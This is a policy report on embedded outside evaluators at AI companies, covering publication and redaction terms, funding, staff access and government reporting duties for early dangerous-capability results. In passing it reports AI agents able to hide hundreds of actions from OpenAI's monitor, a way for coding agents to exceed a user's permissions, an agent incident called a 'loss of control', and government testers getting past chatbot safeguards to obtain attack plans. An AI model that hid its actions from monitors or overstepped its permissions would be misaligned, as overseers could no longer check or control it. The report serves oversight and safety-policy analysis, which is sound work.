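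That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

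### Two promises and a letter

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Neither phrase covers the case where the evidence for a finding is also a trade secret. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a training method rewards a model for deceiving people. The evaluator may have to describe the method to support that conclusion, and a rival could then copy it. The company could leave the conclusion in the report but remove most of the evidence for it.

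Evaluators and other researchers published their own terms six days later. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a body that publishes standards for outside testing, asks for at least the following:

- Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them or give them other significant business, and no payment depends on what they find.
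- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms they work under. They can also speak promptly and without a filter to the company's board and "other privileged oversight bodies".
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even when the findings are unwelcome.
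- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter would let companies redact a report to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, but only through a "time-limited" process. It does not specify how many days the process may take or who decides whether a sentence reveals a trade secret. More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the letter by October.

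OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. The Forum's letter had mentioned time for redaction but not for repairs.

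### What the companies asked for in October

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5, more than three weeks after the pledges. By October 8 the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one of them.

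Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it.

An approval right contradicts Amodei's words, at least for new evaluators. Some review makes practical sense, because a team that has never worked inside the company may misread its records. But the company could correct errors by commenting on a draft, without the power to block it. New evaluators also have the most reason to avoid a quarrel, because they hope to be invited back. Reuters does not report when an evaluator stops counting as new.

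OpenAI told Reuters that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. That would be an improvement on the summer's monitoring study.

### The November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly undermine their developers' controls. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training and help fix problems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens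 AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any contract. Apollo's publication terms come from a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic's terms come from what it told Reuters and from its September statements about access and funding. In the table, "unknown" means that these accounts do not establish the term, though the contract may contain it.

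| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI with METR and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits in talks would use their own money | Unknown; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unknown |
| Access | Promised as comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in September | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | METR: records and versions of the model from one training run. Goodfire: "deep access", undefined |
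| Control of conclusions | The evaluator, if it has worked with Anthropic before | Apollo | Transluce | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; otherwise unknown |
| Redaction | Unknown | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI's stated practice is to redact confidential information |
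| Disclosure of redactions | Unknown | Allowed, with their effect on the conclusions | Allowed if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | OpenAI's stated practice allows it for major redactions |
| Company approval of reports | Reserved for new evaluators | OpenAI says it does not seek approval of the full text | Same statement by OpenAI | Same statement by OpenAI |
| Right to tell a government | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings | Unknown |

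The access falls short of what Altman promised. He had spoken of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. METR had proposed a broader assessment in October, with access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed version would be "less expansive".

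Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, also objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. There could be an innocent reason for this, since checking a monitoring system requires different records from studying how training shapes behaviour. But different terms also make it harder to say what any evaluator should have been able to see. OpenAI replied to critics that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but still concludes that it breaks Altman's pledge.

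The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is the most restrictive known publication term. Transluce will have access to at least one such model and may find something alarming in it, but its public report can cover only released models. If the same agreement had applied in August, Transluce could not have published the early test results on GPT-6 Astra, which was still unreleased.

Transluce can send its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. Adverse findings can therefore reach people outside the team responsible for the work. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it belongs to the board of the foundation connected with the company being assessed, so it is a weaker check than a regulator with no stake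 in OpenAI.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The companies mainly argue that embedded evaluators could carry valuable knowledge to a rival. An evaluator who works at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week might accidentally reveal a training method. One of Reuters's sources said the two sides had discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

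These measures would protect secrets without changing the text of a report, but an employee may speak less freely with a colleague watching. Few people have the skills for this work, and a rule against serving two companies would leave fewer available. It would also make it harder to compare one company's practices with another's.

Publication can also help people misuse a model. If the summer's evaluators had immediately published detailed instructions for evading OpenAI's monitor, anyone with access to its agents could have tried them. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents, which write and run programs, to bypass security limits and use all of a user's permissions. Delaying publication to allow repairs makes sense for weaknesses like these. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, although they had not verified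 this.

Neither argument justifies hiding the conclusion. The sentence "The monitor failed in a serious way, and we have withheld the method" is useful to customers and officials but gives an attacker little information. Cases are harder when the confidential information is itself the evidence. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor missed 40 percent of harmful actions, and OpenAI considers the figure confidential. The evaluator could write that the monitor "missed a substantial share" and that OpenAI had removed the number. Readers would know that a figure was missing, but not whether it was 10 percent or 60.

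Apollo's contract forbids OpenAI to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may still withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Embarrassing facts will often also be confidential, so the rule works only if someone outside the dispute can see the passage and judge OpenAI's reason for removing it.

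Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work, and calls that right essential. Apollo can tell readers which questions it was unable to assess. This protects them from reading too much into a reassuring report, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

Companies also have reason to be cautious because a published finding may help someone suing them, though they mention this less often. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, and the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

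The evaluators' strongest argument is that they may soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports this. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions had reflected a concern that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident.

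A clause guaranteeing editorial control does not solve that problem, because evaluators know that the company decides whether to renew their access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators understand that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Talking to employees

Employees may know about a warning sign that appears in none of the documents an evaluator has requested. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with employees the company has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

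OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list. But an employee who distrusts their manager may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records. If it had no access to those records and OpenAI declined to confirm the account, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report the shutdown. The rule prevents mistaken remarks from being published as findings, but it also lets OpenAI keep true ones out of the report when Apollo cannot verify them.

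These restrictions came soon after a dispute about employees' contact with evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to working with outside evaluators.

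Both explanations could be partly true. An employee who describes an unpublished test to an evaluator is raising a safety matter and may also be sharing sensitive information. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the employees disclosed, whether the evaluators were entitled to receive it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety. None of this is clear from the public statements in CNBC's report. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who believe two people lost their jobs for talking to evaluators are likely to say less.

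California's whistleblower protection may not cover an employee's conversation with an outside evaluator. In its letter, the Forum asks for candid conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators.

### Who pays

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. It also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of that assessment, but METR approved the final text. Donations allow METR to work without payment from the companies. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, roughly five times the contributions it received in 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time employees, too few to work inside every company at once.

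Unpaid evaluators still need the company's permission to enter, and they depend on their donors. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI but relies on it for computing power and on-site equipment.

Anthropic directly funds its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. That partnership appears to break the Forum's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Even if the evaluation fee did not depend on a favourable report, Accenture would have reason to fear that an unfavourable one could harm its other business with Anthropic.

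Anthropic has acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding evaluators. It said the work was important and urgent enough to justify paying for it directly, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Such funding would make an evaluator's income depend less on how harsh its reports are. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. As of September, Anthropic was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

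OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and says that no payment depends on the results. A rule like this prevents a company from paying directly for favorable results, but an evaluator can still lose the next contract. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, fears that evaluators who rely on the large companies for revenue will start "rubber-stamping" their work. Fathom has an interest in that conclusion because it proposes that governments license evaluators, but the worry applies to any auditor whose client can replace it.

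Goodfire's position is harder to classify. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests some independence, but it does not make a team that helps fix the models a disinterested judge of their safety.

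### Interim findings or a final report

Most of the known terms concern reports that an evaluator writes after finishing some or all of its work. Goodfire is the exception, since OpenAI says findings from that work will be published "as the collaboration progresses", though Goodfire's contract may still let OpenAI decide what appears and when. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and another on tests, internal use and whether dangerous reasoning would be detectable. The training report could appear before the four-month project ends, but the terms Mowshowitz quotes include no general right to publish a warning between the two reports. It is not known whether METR may publish interim findings.

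A finding held for the final report can come too late to influence a decision. OpenAI took only 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra. An evaluator could notice a similar problem in the first week of a four-month project but not publish it until after the company had released the model.

Evaluators also have good reasons to wait. METR and Redwood initially had two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, and eventually had six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They also delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. If the team had published after its first visit, it would have had less evidence and less time to catch the agents' mistakes.

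Reports are also delayed to allow time for repairs. The researchers studying OpenAI's monitor finished on August 11 and published their summary on October 22, 72 days later. OpenAI's November post includes a protocol on "publication and responsible disclosure periods". Responsible disclosure means telling whoever can fix a flaw and giving them time to do so before publishing it. Transluce's account gives no time limit for OpenAI's review. Without one, a company can delay a report by taking a long time to repair a flaw or redact text.

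An evaluator could in principle warn a government in confidence while the work continues, but it is unknown whether the November contracts allow this. One of the earlier OpenAI excerpts permitted disclosures required by law or a court order, but that would not cover a voluntary warning.

Transluce can take concerns to the OpenAI board's committee, but its announcement does not say whether an alarming early result would justify doing so before the report is complete. Its team was due to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, which would take the work into January 2027. OpenAI then has the right to receive the report and request redactions before Transluce releases it.

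## Which duties should apply to preliminary dangerous-capability results

When a developer's staff or an embedded evaluator sees an early sign that an unreleased model is dangerous, no American or European law clearly requires anyone to tell a government within days. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to fill that gap. The proposals differ on what should trigger a report, who should receive it, and whether the recipient could stop a release.

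### Proposals for an earlier warning

Security researchers report software flaws to whoever can fix them before publishing. One proposal, coordinated disclosure, would extend this practice to dangerous AI capabilities. The finders of a capability, who may be company testers, outside evaluators, independent researchers or government scientists, would report it to a coordinator, ideally a single government office. The coordinator would judge how urgent the report is and pass it to defenders who can act on it. If a model is good at finding software flaws, the defenders would be software makers and cybersecurity agencies. If it can help design a virus, they would include health officials and the companies that make DNA to order, which could screen their orders more strictly.

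A single coordinator would help a finder who does not know which agency to call. It would also give defenders a head start, provided that attackers do not yet know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. But it is harder to say when the private period should end than it is for software flaws. Software makers can usually patch a flaw, after which the finder can safely publish, but there is no equivalent patch to protect a population against a new virus.

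*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn how a developer built its model. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, accounts of near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to share its own information to receive that of others. Reports to other developers and experts could leave out the developer's name, but a government with good security would see it.

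Several of the contributors worked at Google DeepMind, which would both submit and receive these reports. The scheme would protect the company's trade secrets but expose its test results to competitors. Kolt and colleagues ask whether developers should report a set number of days before or after release, or when a model crosses a risk threshold, but they do not choose among these options.

Arnold and Llerena focus on which events should trigger a report. They would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. They suggest unexpected results, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. The duty would cover unreleased models and would apply even if no one was hurt. Because so many events would qualify, the first report could be short, and the law could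 require longer reports only for a narrower class of events. An agency would be able to revise the list as some events became familiar, and to demand details missing from the first report.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal AI rules in June 2026. OpenAI's plan, which Khan (2026) examines clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The plan would also replace the state laws, and Khan warns that Congress might remove those laws years before the federal tests were ready. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

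As Khan describes them, both plans focus on the decision to release a model. A worrying result may come months earlier, while the developer is still training the model or already using it internally.

### A half-finished trial

A hypothetical case shows how much the rules differ. A large Californian developer that has signed the European Code of Practice recruits 80 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that resembles a difficult step in making a biological weapon. It randomly assigns half of them to use an unreleased model, whose refusals the developer has switched off, and the other half to use an ordinary search engine.

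By March 1, 40 people have finished. Of the 20 with the model, 9 have succeeded, compared with 4 of the 20 without it. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −3 to 53 points. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur in about one trial in 11.

Only the Californian and European rules apply to this developer by law. The table applies the two American rules for chemicals and drugs as if they covered AI models.

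| Rule | Status | Trigger | Does the result meet it? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, section 8(e) | Analogy | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | Probably | 30 calendar days after the company obtains it | Environmental Protection Agency |
| Drug trials, 21 CFR 312.32 | Analogy | Evidence that the drug caused serious, unexpected harm, or a test finding that suggests significant risk to people | Probably not yet | 15 calendar days after the sponsor decides it is reportable | Food and Drug Administration and the investigators |
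| SB 53, incidents | Law | Critical safety incident | No | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, internal use | Law | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Doubtful | Usually every three months | The same office |
| EU Code, incidents | Law and voluntary code | Serious incident | No | 2 to 15 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code, model report | Law and voluntary code | Placing the model on the market | Not yet | When the model goes on the market | European AI Office |

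The chemical rule would probably have covered Gardner's mouse result. The case for reporting is stronger here because this trial has a proper control group and the possible harm is mass death. The interval for the trial's result includes the possibility of no effect, but the rule does not require conclusive evidence. The case would be even stronger if the model had also done well on written virology questions. The developer would have until March 31 to report the result.

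The answer is different under the drug rule because success at the task is the outcome this trial was designed to measure. A drug sponsor usually leaves such interim results to a data monitoring committee. The developer would not have seen the figures on March 1, and the committee would probably have let the trial continue, because a stopping threshold like the 0.1 percent used in the breast cancer trial SENOMAC is far stricter than one chance in 11. Someone could instead treat the trial as a laboratory finding that suggests a significant risk to people. The sponsor would then have to report it, but only after deciding that it qualified.

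This kind of study also differs from a drug trial in who is in danger. A drug trial's monitoring committee can protect patients by stopping the trial, but stopping this one would protect nobody, because the 80 volunteers are safe. The people at risk are outside the trial and have no committee acting for them. A committee for this kind of study would therefore need the power to warn a government in confidence while the trial continues. The RECOVERY trial's committee had good reasons for refusing to give a regulator its interim figures, but it could act on those figures itself.

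SB 53 and the European Code, the two sets of rules that bind this developer, would not require it to report the result promptly. The result is not an incident under either, and the developer could leave it out of its quarterly summary to California, which covers only risks from internal use. If the developer did not release the model, neither set of rules would clearly require it to tell anyone about the trial.

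Arnold and Llerena's trigger would probably cover the result, but how much it should change an official's mind depends on what the official believed before. The observed figures are about four times as likely if the true success rates are 45 and 20 percent as if both groups' true rate is 32.5 percent. An official who had put the chance of such a large effect at 10 percent should now put it at about 32 percent, while one who had put it at 1 percent should now put it at only 4 percent. These figures slightly overstate the strength of the evidence, because they compare no effect with exactly the effect the trial observed.

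Given the losses assumed in this report's opening example, a confidential notice was justified above 11 percent and a public announcement above 37.5 percent. At 32 percent, the developer should tell the government but wait before telling everyone else. At 4 percent, it need not do either. A developer could exploit these thresholds by claiming that officials already expected the result, or that they would not have believed it. This would be harder if the government listed reportable results before the trial. The list might include any controlled trial in which novices with the model succeed at least one and a half times as often as novices without it, regardless of the confidence interval.

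The deadline needs to be shorter than the one for chemicals. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra, so a developer could finish its follow-up before a 30-day limit expired. Arnold and Llerena would allow relaxed deadlines for most events that do not need a rapid response from the police or others. Where an early report would interfere with urgent repairs, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account later. That order would suit preliminary results too. A developer could describe the trial, the interim figures and its immediate precautions on one page within three days, and finish its analysis afterwards.

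### Publishing a conclusion and withholding the method

One objection to disclosure is that it may create an information hazard, a danger that comes from spreading true information. If the developer in the invented case published the steps on which the model had helped most, attackers would learn what to ask it. Confidential reports carry less of this risk, but Kolt and colleagues note that criminals could intercept them or recipients could misuse them.

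In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a chatbot test without the most dangerous details. Its investigators had covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid (MeriTalk, 2026). All four chatbots' safeguards blocked some requests, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

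GAO published that conclusion but withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot had produced which plan. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO described the general types of technique its investigators used, but removed a detail from one plan so that nobody could use the report as a blueprint.

The companies could examine more than the public could. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. A developer needs the exact requests to repair its safeguards, but voters and legislators need to know only that the safeguards failed.

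Partial publication makes a finding harder to check. Readers had to trust GAO that the plans were "largely viable", although GAO explained how it consulted experts and what it had not tested. Customers also could not tell which product had done what. In this case, naming the products would have done little to help customers choose between them, because the chatbots had faced different scenarios, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

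The larger weakness was delay. GAO tested the chatbots in spring, dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18. By then, all four companies could say that their products had improved. A full report like this can inform Congress, but it is too slow to serve as the first warning.

Confidentiality can also conceal a result for reasons unrelated to attackers. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days probing AI systems in an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and a safety company. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes how the agency never published the finished report, reportedly to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The agency declined to comment, so the motive is unconfirmed,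 but a government that receives warnings in confidence can withhold them.

A duty to notify the government should therefore include a deadline for publishing at least the conclusion. In the hypothetical case, a public statement could give the number of participants, the success rates and the confidence interval while withholding the task and the model's answers. Officials might postpone publication if the result alone would encourage theft of the model, but they should have to renew the postponement and give reasons to someone outside the agency.

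Developers' redactions would also need a check. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan would let a company write its own report and decide which parts to withhold as security matters or trade secrets. She proposes that the company also file a complete copy with a regulator, and that someone else settle disputes over redactions. The regulator could then see whether a missing passage contained dangerous instructions or only something embarrassing to the company.

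### The volume of weak warnings

A low threshold for reporting could overwhelm officials with reports, as it did at the Food and Drug Administration, where about six of every seven urgent reports in one sample were of little or no use. Kolt and colleagues list recipients' lack of capacity as one of the main obstacles to their scheme.

For now, officials could manage the number of notices. Khan counts roughly five leading American developers. If each tested for five dangers every three months, they would produce 100 sets of results a year. Even if every set triggered a notice and each notice took officials 100 hours to examine, the work would require about five full-time staff. The Environmental Protection Agency receives more than five times as many notices about chemicals.

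That estimate could soon be out of date, because analysts expect more than 200 models to exceed the size threshold in the state laws by 2030. Developers can also run automated tests thousands of times during training. Requiring a notice for every high score would recreate the drug regulator's problem, so a developer should combine scores related to the same suspected ability into one notice. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine some reports and send them periodically. Periodic reports suit gradual improvements, but a sudden result like the one in the invented trial should not wait three months.

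A precise trigger for reporting is difficult to write. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. OpenAI's plan relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. These examples are a reason to start with a short list of test results that officials can recognise, and to add to it as they learn which notices were useful.

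A false alarm does little harm if the notice is short and confidential, but officials should record what happened after each notice. If only one in 50 notices from a particular kind of test led to a confirmed finding, the agency could raise the reporting threshold only for that kind of test.

### The incentive not to test

A company that must report bad results may prefer not to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this objection in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm sells a different product with an expected harm *h* that nobody knows at first. The firm can pay *k* to learn *h*, and *k* varies between firms. Customers bear the harm, so they buy only if the product is worth at least its price plus the harm they expect.

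Write *π*(*h*) for the firm's profit when customers believe the harm is *h*, and *E* for an average over all the possible values of *h*. If the firm must disclose whatever it learns, testing gives it an average profit of *E*(*π*(*h*)). Without a test, customers assume average harm and the profit is *π*(*E*(*h*)). The firm therefore tests only if

*k* ≤ *E*(*π*(*h*)) − *π*(*E*(*h*)).

Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers are suspicious of a silent firm, but they cannot tell whether it hid a bad result or never ran a test. The firm therefore loses less by staying silent than by admitting to a serious danger.

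Suppose half of all products are safe and half are dangerous. A firm earns 25 if customers know its product is safe, 1 if they know it is dangerous, and 9 if they assume average harm. If firms must disclose test results, a firm that tests earns 13 on average, 4 more than without testing. If disclosure is voluntary, suppose suspicion reduces a silent firm's profit to 5. A firm that tests then earns 25 after a good result and 5 after a bad one, or 15 on average, which is 10 more than without testing. If the test costs 6, the firm will run it only if it is allowed to hide a bad result.

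The extra tests can benefit customers, who learn about more of the safe products. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule may be better for society, depending on whether this gain outweighs the silence about dangerous products and the cost of the tests.

The disclosure model is a poor guide to dangerous AI capabilities. Most victims of a biological attack would have no dealings with the developer, so its customers might pay just as much for an AI model that could help an attacker. In the disclosure model, voluntary disclosure helps by bringing out more good news, but a government preparing for an attack needs the bad news. The disclosure model also assumes that customers see the results. A confidential notice would reduce the developer's sales less and should therefore discourage testing less, though developers would again have a reason to avoid testing if the government delayed every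 AI model it was notified about.

Other economic models reach different conclusions about whether firms need more encouragement to investigate. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that making sellers disclose what they know is socially desirable. Schweizer's *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* (2017) also found that a party with all the bargaining power will often spend too much on information if it may keep the results secret. Neither model shows that AI developers test too much, but the theory does not provide a general case for secrecy.

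Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be best if the government could also regulate testing perfectly. A law could approximate this by setting minimum tests, as Arnold and Llerena recommend, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to set them well. They note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. An AI developer could similarly pass a required written test on virology without ever finding out how much its model helps a novice in a laboratory.

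A useful minimum would therefore cover how developers test as well as what they test for. It could require developers to run the specified tests before wide internal use and again before release, make a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities, and include a control group when the concern is that a model could help novices. If developers registered each trial before it began, an official could ask what had happened to a trial that never produced a result. The first requirements would be crude because, as Khan notes, testers have no agreed methods even for cyber and biological dangers, but developers could no longer choose not to test at all.

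Developers also fear that lawyers will use their reports against them. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from legal liability arising from participation in the reporting scheme. This protection should be narrow. It could reasonably stop a plaintiff from treating an early notice as an admission, since American drug sponsors may already report an injury without admitting that the drug caused it. But it should not excuse a developer that reported a danger and then released the model without safeguards.

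Kolt and colleagues propose that each developer in a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as it takes part in good faith. This would discourage a company from joining for the publicity and leaving at the first bad result, but a company that expected bad results could still decline to join.

### Capability, harm and defence

Critics can also object that a dangerous ability found in a test does not by itself injure anyone. An attacker still needs materials, skill and time, and may meet other defences. Homeland Security Newswire argues that how much the GAO result matters depends on the defences behind the chatbots, though it adds that most of those are unfinished. GAO itself said that an attack's success would depend on more than the information supplied. Some of the chatbots' answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

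Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift, meaning how much the chatbots added to what a person could already do without them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test, per GAO* (2026). If an investigator could have found the same information in an afternoon with a search engine, the chatbots created little new danger. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its task.

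That objection doesn't apply to the invented trial, because its control group used a search engine. But the trial tested a model without refusals, and members of the public would normally use one with them. Those safeguards can fail, as GAO investigators showed when they got past the safeguards of all four products. Someone who stole the model could also use it without the company's filters. A notice should therefore state both what the model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards held when testers tried to defeat them.

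Some dangerous abilities, such as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, are also useful for defence. Similarly, knowledge of viruses can help people develop vaccines. This is a strong argument against banning a model over a preliminary result. It also makes early notice more valuable, because defenders can use the ability only if they know about it.

A software maker can often repair a flaw in days, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and has to reach millions of people. In biology, a model that helps attackers and defenders equally may therefore favour attackers at first. When a preliminary result concerns biology, the government should hear of it sooner than it would for software, and the developer should be slower to release the model.

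### Repeating the test

The proposals give much more detail about the first warning than about confirming or refuting it. In the table, "open" means a position does not settle the point. Some other entries are inferred from a proposal rather than stated in it.

| Position | Who repeats the test | By when | Development and internal use meanwhile | If the concern is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
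| Rule modelled on chemicals | The company, if it chooses | No date | Continue | A further notice only "if appropriate" |
| Rule modelled on drug trials | The original team finishes its trial, watched by a committee | The trial's planned end | Continue unless the committee's advice changes this | Results on a public register, normally within a year |
| Coordinated disclosure | Government experts, with the company's help | Open | Continue with tighter security | The coordinator tells every defender it alerted |
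| Kolt and colleagues | Government, alone or with auditors; rivals check their own models | Open | Open | The same recipients learn of it |
| Arnold and Llerena | The company investigates and officials can demand details | A fuller report once the matter is resolved | The company explains how and when it will resume | The fuller report says so |
| OpenAI's federal plan | The Commerce Department's centre | Before release, unless it misses its deadline | Open | Open |
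| Anthropic's federal plan | Open | Before release | Open, but the government can block a release | Open |
| Voluntary disclosure | The company, if it chooses | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides |

In the invented case, the developer should finish its trial as planned, but the result will probably not settle the matter. Even if the true success rates are 45 and 20 percent, a trial with 40 people in each group has only about a two-in-three chance of a statistically significant result, and would need about 54 in each group for an 80 percent chance. Large early differences often shrink, and if the true rates are 35 and 20 percent, the trial would need about 138 in each group for the same 80 percent chance.

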